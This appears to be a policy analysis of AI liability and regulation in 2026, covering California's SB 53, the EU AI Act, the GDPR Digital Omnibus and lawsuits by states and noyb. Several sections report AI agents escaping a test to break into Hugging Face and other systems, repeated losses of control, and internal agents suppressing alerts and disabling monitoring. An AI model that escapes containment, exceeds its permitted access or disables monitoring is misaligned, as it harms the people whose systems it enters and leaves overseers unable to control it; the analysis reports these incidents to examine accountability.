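For a developer with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum European fine would be $600 million, while a single penalty under California's SB 53 would be $1 million, or 0.005 per cent of revenue. SB 53 may influence such a company more through publicity and whistleblowers than through fines.

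None of these laws gives the public a complaint procedure as strong as the GDPR's. A person can sue a data protection authority for ignoring a complaint, but has no equivalent right if the AI Office does nothing. European consumer organisations may have another option, because the EU added the AI Act to the list of laws they can enforce through representative actions. They can seek an injunction against a breach that "may harm" consumers collectively, so they don't have to show that anyone has already been harmed. They would still have to persuade a national court to judge a frontier developer's risk assessment, which would be ambitious for a first case.

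The Midas Project, a US group that monitors AI companies, made an early attempt to use SB 53. In February 2026 it accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as high, and Midas argued that this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research.

OpenAI answered that these safeguards were necessary only if a high-risk model could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests had found no such ability. It admitted that the framework was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) also quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who thought the documents were clear.

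Midas's complaint is persuasive on procedure. OpenAI published its narrower interpretation with the model, although it could have amended the framework first, as SB 53 allows. The allegation doesn't settle whether the release was dangerous. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so Midas obtained publicity and an explanation but no visible enforcement. The dispute also exposes a weakness in holding companies to plans they write themselves, since their lawyers will recommend vaguer promises if precise ones lead to penalties.

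SB 53 then did not cover a much more serious event. It requires developers to report a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury, and OpenAI's agents had injured nobody. A separate provision covers models that deceive their developer, but only under narrow conditions. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, had earlier proposed a stricter law, which California's governor vetoed. In *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), he said that settling for SB 53 had been a mistake.

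Illinois has since gone further by explicitly regulating development as well as deployment and requiring annual outside audits, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the incident and the new laws.

### The agent incidents of 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents running on its experimental models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. California alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and that OpenAI noticed only after Hugging Face told it. Anthropic then disclosed that one of its models had reached three outside organisations during testing, and Meta reported a similar breakout. According to California, OpenAI's agents were later found to have also attacked public information websites and foreign government databases containing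 health data.

Hugging Face had the clearest private claim. It could sue for negligence to recover its repair costs without proving that OpenAI intended the attack. A claim under the federal computer crime law would be harder, because that law requires intentional access and OpenAI could argue that it didn't intend any. People whose information was in a database that agents entered would have to show what harm they suffered, as the people in TransUnion's files had to.

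Huxiu reported in early September that Hugging Face had not publicly tried to hold OpenAI liable and had instead worked with it to repair the damage. Hugging Face's chief executive also called for a law requiring companies to disclose such attacks. Weil's proposal depends on a victim in this position bringing a claim, and the incident shows why one might not. The attack did limited damage but revealed a possible route to something far worse. Hugging Face was the organisation best placed to sue, but it had sound commercial reasons to cooperate because its business depends on AI developers.

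Governments had fewer reasons to hold back. On 3 August, Iowa and 14 other states asked OpenAI for transparency, according to 1430 KASI's *Iowa, 14 Other States Asking for Transparency, Accountability, From Open AI* (2026). California opened a formal investigation that month and served the company with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

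The eight states that sued OpenAI on 14 October, mainly over ChatGPT's effects on users, also included the agents in their complaints. They cite OpenAI's own account of the Hugging Face attack as evidence against its promises of safety, though a court may ask how a family choosing a chatbot was misled about an internal test. Bernard and Hendrix describe a separate count by Iowa that challenges the testing of autonomous agents more directly. If a judge accepts that count, OpenAI could not fix the problem just by rewriting its advertisements.

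California's suit of 16 November focuses on the agents. Besides deception, it alleges a public nuisance, meaning conduct that threatens the rights or safety of a whole community. The state wants the court to order safer practices and make OpenAI give up profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A judge can order a company to remove a nuisance before it causes further harm. California courts have done so with lead paint, making manufacturers pay to clean up homes where children might otherwise be poisoned.

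The nuisance claim is promising but uncertain. Lead paint is in identifiable buildings, whereas agents in a laboratory threaten anyone whose computers are online. Courts also disagree about how far nuisance law should extend. Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused in 2021 to apply it to the marketing of opioids, partly because it thought legislators, not judges, should manage social problems. OpenAI will probably make a similar argument about AI testing.

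California's evidence includes an admission that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Some of those episodes may have been trivial, and OpenAI may have looked for them more carefully than its competitors did. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that every major laboratory has identified the same problem and that the suit appears to single OpenAI out. Bonta has said he is also looking closely at Anthropic (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*). If the problem is shared, that is a stronger argument for an industry-wide rule than for leaving OpenAI alone.

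### What OpenAI changed before any court acted

By late August, OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, and the company was rewriting its safety rules. By November, it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents act against its instructions.

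These changes began before any state sued over the agents, so the October and November cases can't have caused them. The attack is the obvious cause, and the demand from 15 states and California's investigation may have added pressure. There is no evidence that a private claim or a non-profit's lawsuit prompted the pause.

OpenAI also asked California on 21 August to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing, although it had lobbied against the bill a year earlier. An expert interviewed by Fortune (2026) suggested that the request might create an obstacle for competitors. Safety and competitive advantage are both plausible motives, and a self-interested proposal can still improve the law. OpenAI did not say whether it would monitor models during training if California did not amend the law, which is a good reason not to rely on its voluntary changes.

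The changes had not solved the problem by autumn. OpenAI reported in October that agents used inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. A court order could add deadlines, outside checks and penalties for returning to earlier practices, much as the ACLU's settlement made Clearview's voluntary promise enforceable. California will need technical staff to draft and supervise such an order. Hirst and Hossain note in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that Bonta's office plans to hire an AI expert and investigative technologists.

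### The European Commission's planned investigations

The European Commission can investigate a frontier developer without a complaint or proof that anyone suffered a loss. Its AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained enforcement powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By mid-October it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the agent incidents, after finding the documents they had provided voluntarily insufficient. The topics of the office's requests included security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

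Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' answers. It also wanted to know whether the agents had reached any EU-based organisations.

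The main legal dispute is whether the AI Act covers a model that its developer is still testing. The act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Another provision excludes research and testing before a model's release, and a third excludes models made solely for scientific research. On a literal reading, a developer could lose control of its most powerful model without breaching the act if it had never offered that model to anyone. Huxiu sees this as a structural gap in a law designed around finished products.

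There are also respectable arguments that the act covers some models kept inside the company. Its preamble indicates that such a model can count as being on the market unless it is used purely internally, isn't essential to a product or service for others, and doesn't affect people's rights. The law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges advises that models used only internally are generally outside the act, subject to those conditions. The conditions could matter a great deal here, because a research model that helps to build the next version of ChatGPT might be essential to a product, and one that breaks into a database of health records plainly affects people's rights.

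*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) identifies four possible ways to bring internal models within the act, as well as objections based on the research exclusions. The act's exclusion for testing doesn't cover tests "in real world conditions", but the act defines such a test as a trial of a system for its intended purpose. OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack Hugging Face, so it is harder to argue that their activity on the internet was a real-world test and therefore falls outside the exclusion.

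The Commission may be able to avoid part of the dispute. OpenAI said that an internal model had the "broadest" role, which implies that at least one other model took part. If OpenAI had released that other model in the EU, the research exclusions would offer less protection. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission could also examine whether the two companies properly assessed the models they already sell, using the escapes as evidence of what related systems can do.

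Reporting duties raise the same problem. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack. Lawfare's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the act required OpenAI to do so, but that the duty may not cover future incidents. A developer that uses its strongest model only internally would have the best argument for not reporting an incident. If the Commission loses on the research exclusions, the EU will have to amend the act or rely on developers to report voluntarily.

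## How do companies and governments respond to the cases?

Companies can reduce a case's effect by keeping a product out of Europe, settling before a judge rules, or putting less in writing. Governments can change the law a case depends on. In October 2026 the EU's member states backed an amendment to the GDPR that would weaken the main argument in noyb's complaints about AI training. The European Parliament has not yet taken a position.

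### Products withheld from Europe

In July 2024, a month after it paused training on Europeans' posts, Meta told the news site Axios that it would not release its next Llama models in the EU because it found the regulatory environment unpredictable. These models could process images as well as text. When they came out that September, the licence excluded people and companies based in the EU, although Europeans could still use products others built with them. The restriction therefore fell mainly on European developers, who had no part in the dispute.

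Meta had reason to worry, because a European regulator can order a company to erase an unlawfully trained model. It had also argued that AI trained without European data would serve Europeans badly. But in March 2025 it launched its AI assistant in 41 European countries with a model it had not trained on EU users' data, so it could evidently offer the service without that data.

A delay can also improve a product. In June 2023 Google postponed the European launch of Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini, after the DPC complained that it had not seen Google's data protection assessment. Google launched Bard there a month later with clearer information and more controls for users. The Llama restriction brought Europeans no such improvement, and Meta could use it to argue for changing the law.

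### Settlements without a ruling

Tanya O'Carroll, a British human rights campaigner, sued Meta in 2022, arguing that targeted advertising is direct marketing, which people in the UK have an absolute right to refuse. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, intervened in support of that view. In March 2025, days before the trial, Meta agreed to stop using her data to target advertisements at her. The settlement avoided a precedent on whether millions of other users could demand the same. Meta said it disagreed with her claims and that a business can't be forced to give its services away. Later that year it offered British users a paid version without advertisements, and the case and the ICO's pressure probably contributed to that change.

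*Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), by the legal scholar Marc Galanter, explains how a company that expects many similar lawsuits can settle the ones it is likely to lose and fight the ones it is likely to win. Over time, the published rulings make the law look more favourable to the company than the full set of claims would suggest.

Confidentiality adds to the problem. Because Character.AI and Google kept the terms of their settlement with Megan Garcia and other families secret, nobody outside knows whether they promised any changes, and other claimants may never see any documents the companies handed over. A good defence of such settlements is that a bereaved parent may want money and privacy more than a trial about their child's last months. Legislators can limit the secrecy without banning settlements. Florida, where Garcia sued, has had a law since 1990 that makes agreements unenforceable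 if they conceal a public hazard, including a dangerous product. Courts do not appear to have ruled on whether it covers chatbots.

### Writing less down

In October 2025, a judge in the District of Columbia's case against Meta over harm to teenagers found that the company's lawyers had advised researchers to remove or limit findings to reduce its liability. She held that lawyer-client confidentiality did not protect those conversations. Meta called them routine legal advice and said it had deleted no research. Google had earlier let employees' chat messages disappear after 24 hours while it faced antitrust cases. The judge in the case over its search engine criticised its efforts to "avoid creating a paper trail", though Google said it took its duty to preserve evidence seriously.

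There is no comparable public evidence about safety research at a frontier developer, but lawsuits clearly give developers a reason not to investigate or record risks. States suing OpenAI have used its own reports of losing control of its agents as evidence against it. A competitor that never counted such episodes would have less evidence to hand over if it were sued. American courts can punish a company for destroying evidence once it expects a lawsuit, but they generally can't punish it for failing to investigate a risk or write up the result.

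Some existing rules reduce this incentive. In American federal courts, claimants can't use a later safety improvement to prove that the original product was defective. Since 2005, US law has also let hospitals send reports of medical errors to approved safety organisations without making those reports available to people who sue. A similar rule for AI incidents might encourage developers to be frank with one another. It could also keep the best evidence from an injured user, so it should protect only the shared report, not the underlying test results.

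### The antitrust suit over a slowdown

Litigation can also discourage developers from cooperating on safety. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). As of early December, no court appears to have ruled on the claim.

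The subscribers' case looks weak if their only evidence is public statements. US antitrust law requires an agreement, and the Supreme Court held in 2007 that claimants need facts that suggest an agreement, not just similar behaviour. The law also allows competitors to lobby together for regulation.

A private pact between developers to pause training would carry much more antitrust risk. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding. The society argued that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was too dangerous. Successful claimants can recover three times their losses, so a cautious lawyer might advise a developer to avoid even useful conversations with rivals about when to stop a training run.

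This worry predates the lawsuit. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would be quicker than an exemption, but it would not bind a court hearing a private claim.

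### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws, in November 2025. The part that postponed some AI Act deadlines has been in force since July 2026. The part on data protection is still under negotiation and would add an article on AI to the GDPR. The Commission called it Article 88c, and the Council of the EU, where member states' governments negotiate, calls it Article 88bis.

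| | Current law | Commission, November 2025 | Council, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis for AI training | Legitimate interests can be enough, in the EDPB's opinion | The GDPR would say so, unless another law requires consent | The GDPR would say so |
| Right to object | Depends on the person's situation, and the company can refuse on compelling grounds | Unconditional | The existing right |
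| Sensitive data left in training material | No specific exception | Allowed if removing it would take disproportionate effort | Allowed only if the company collected it incidentally; it must delete what it finds or, if it can't, keep it out of answers |
| Pseudonymised data (names replaced by codes) | Depends on who can identify the person | Narrower definition of personal data | Same definition, but the data is not personal for a recipient who can't identify anyone |

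noyb describes the Council's text as a "digital expropriation" under which any use of personal data for AI would automatically be lawful. The fullest account of the text, KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), doesn't support the word "automatically". A developer would still have to weigh its interests against people's rights, because that test is part of the legal basis. noyb is on firmer ground when it says that the Council's safeguards add little. As noyb points out, the Council refers to a right to object that people already have. The Commission had proposed an unconditional right, as Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development* explains, so on this point the governments' version protects people less than the original.

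Another concern is that the amendment covers operating an AI system as well as training one, and that it applies to people who have never used the developer's products.

### How the Council changed its mind

Member states opposed the AI article for much of 2026. They did so explicitly in April, under the Cypriot presidency, but Agence Europe's headline, *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, proved premature. The June compromise still left the article out, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). Ireland took over the presidency in July. By September noyb had published a leaked Irish draft that restored the article, and the Council agreed its position on 21 October.

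*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against that position. noyb lists Germany among the supporters of the AI article. These accounts can both be right, because Germany objected to other matters, including cookies, trade secrets and the lack of an impact assessment. Estonia did object to the AI article. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co.* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that Estonia, Bulgaria and Latvia argued that the GDPR should not have special rules for one technology. Spain wanted companies to still have to justify using real people's data.

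Companies lobbied during this time. *Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa* (Duffy and Vranken, 2026) includes an email from March in which Meta's chief lobbyist for the Nordic countries asked a Danish official to discuss reports that the Council was undoing some of the Commission's proposals. The email proves that Meta was concerned, but not that the lobbying changed anyone's vote, and Denmark was already one of the countries pressing for further changes to the law.

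### Reasons for and against the AI article

The Commission wants to make European companies more productive by cutting paperwork and giving them better access to data for AI. It relies on Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, according to its *Digital Package*. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) gives the promised saving as €5 billion by 2029, but that figure covers the whole package and is of little use for judging the AI article. The Irish minister Thomas Byrne also cited lower compliance costs and more innovation in a statement on the Council's agreement (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

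Industry's main reason for supporting the article is legal certainty. The European AI Forum, an association of AI companies, says that uncertainty has led European developers to train their models outside the EU. It calls the article a clarification and denies that it creates an exception to the GDPR (EAIF, 2026). CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026) also counts the article as a gain for European AI. CERRE is a Brussels think tank whose members include large technology companies and regulators.

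This is a fair point about small companies, which can't afford years of argument over whether they needed consent. But the EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor said in February 2026 that the article was unnecessary, because the EDPB's opinion already accepts legitimate interests. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the two bodies want clearer rules on how a company must carry out the balancing test if legislators keep the article. Unlike the opinion, though, an article of the GDPR would bind courts.

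noyb expects the largest American companies to benefit most, because few European firms have comparable collections of data or the money to use them. That is plausible for Google and Meta, which have held people's messages and posts for two decades. A European start-up that trains on public web pages could benefit too. EDRi (2026) accepts that legitimate interests can sometimes be a valid basis but objects to a special provision that ties it to large-scale AI development.

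### noyb's survey of professionals

noyb's July 2025 survey, in which people overstated their working hours, also offers evidence on which GDPR rules are a burden. It drew 1,190 responses, mostly from data protection officers. noyb excluded people who had answered less than three-quarters of the questions or whose organisations were not subject to the GDPR, which left 510.

The respondents rated answering requests for access to data as relatively little work and very useful to the people concerned. They didn't consider reporting data breaches a major burden. But the Omnibus would cut back both duties. Under the Council's version, companies could refuse excessive access requests more easily and would have to tell regulators only about breaches likely to cause a high risk. Access requests matter to litigants because they are often the only way to find out what data a company holds. Uber drivers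 have used them to defend their rights at work, according to netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus*.

Of the respondents working for organisations that decide how to use data, 82 per cent said that risk assessments reach a predetermined result. This is relevant to the AI article because a developer would also assess itself under the balancing test for AI training, although that test is a different exercise. Respondents were keener on fixed rules, with 91 per cent wanting a list of prohibited uses and 83 per cent a list of permitted ones. Such lists would also make complaints easier to decide.

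The survey has serious limits. noyb recruited respondents as it did for its 2023 survey, so its followers are probably over-represented again. People from Ireland, Denmark and Germany were also over-represented. Most respondents worked for organisations with at least 500 employees, although the Commission justifies its reforms partly by the burden on small ones. noyb ran the survey four months before the Commission published its proposal and reported no results on AI training, so the survey doesn't show what these professionals think of the new article.

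### Parliament and the pending complaints

Two members with opposing views lead the European Parliament's work on the package. Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat, says she will accept no compromise on data protection. Aura Salla, a conservative who once headed Meta's EU affairs office, wants real deregulation and argues that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it lets them use data. In October they were working through more than 1,500 amendments. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and only then can it negotiate a final text with the Council and the Commission.

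noyb's *Ranking* graded more than 1,000 of the amendments by their effect on privacy. Only the social democrats, the Greens and the Left had clearly positive scores, and together they hold about a third of the seats. The liberals scored zero overall, though some of them resisted the Commission's plans more than almost anyone else. noyb chose the grading criteria, and a count of amendments doesn't predict how people will vote on a compromise, but it does suggest that the AI article could pass.

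If it does, noyb's complaints against Meta and X over AI training would be weakened the most, because noyb could no longer argue that training always requires consent. It could still argue that a company took too much data, informed people badly or collected sensitive information on purpose. Authorities would normally judge past training by the law in force at the time, so they could still fine a company for it. Any order about future training would have to follow the new law.

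The complaints about ChatGPT's false statements are safer, because the article would not remove the GDPR's accuracy rule. The Scale AI complaints are harder to assess, because the company might argue that it monitors workers to develop AI, and a regulator would have to decide whether the article covers this monitoring.

### Costs for the groups that sue

Fighting the Omnibus has already reduced noyb's capacity to litigate. In its annual report announcement, noyb said that the policy work left fewer resources for other matters. Its annual income of about €1.56 million is roughly €3,800 for each of its 408 pending cases. A suit as expensive as Schrems's 2014 case against Facebook would use about an eighth of one year's income.

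Losing can add to the expense, because in most of Europe the loser pays at least part of the winner's legal costs. noyb had to contribute to the DPC's costs when it withdrew its Irish case. American litigants usually pay only their own lawyers, who in injury cases often work for a share of the award. That fee arrangement suits a family with a large claim, but it does little for a non-profit that wants only an injunction.

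Companies can add to these costs. In 2025, while Elon Musk was suing it, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven non-profits that had criticised its restructuring, including Encode and The Midas Project. It asked about their funding and said it wanted to know whether Musk was backing them. That was a legitimate question in a case brought by a competitor, but the demands went to groups with few staff. The Midas Project's founder said insurers then refused to cover it.

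Dependence on donors is also a weakness. noyb had 5,560 supporting members in late October 2026, so it is less vulnerable to losing one large backer than a group that relies on a single foundation grant. But supporters are more likely to fund a case against Meta than a dispute about procedural deadlines, even if the deadlines matter more.

### Who chooses the priorities?

noyb and the Digital Freedom Fund are unelected, but their choices influence which companies regulators investigate. A large complaint takes up regulators' staff, who might otherwise help people whose complaints get less publicity. noyb's institutional supporters include the City of Vienna, an Austrian ministry and DuckDuckGo, which competes with Google in search. Because noyb has filed complaints against Google, critics can reasonably ask whether it has a conflict of interest. But most of noyb's income comes from supporters'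 fees and donations, which limits how much any sponsor could influence it.

The usual reply to the charge that these cases are undemocratic is that non-profits can only ask regulators and courts to act. Elected legislators wrote the GDPR and gave these groups the right to complain, and regulators and judges decide whether the complaints are valid. Legislators can also change the law when they dislike the result, as the EU's member states are now trying to do. Companies are no more democratic when they lobby or appeal, and they can spend far more on both.

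This reply is convincing about how cases are decided but less so about how they are chosen. A regulator can reject a bad complaint, but unless it opens its own inquiry, it can't rule on a problem nobody has raised. Groups could meet some of the criticism by publishing how they choose cases and which ones they turn down. Better-funded regulators that opened more of their own investigations would address more of it, because public enforcement priorities would then depend less on what a few donors and twenty people in Vienna consider important.
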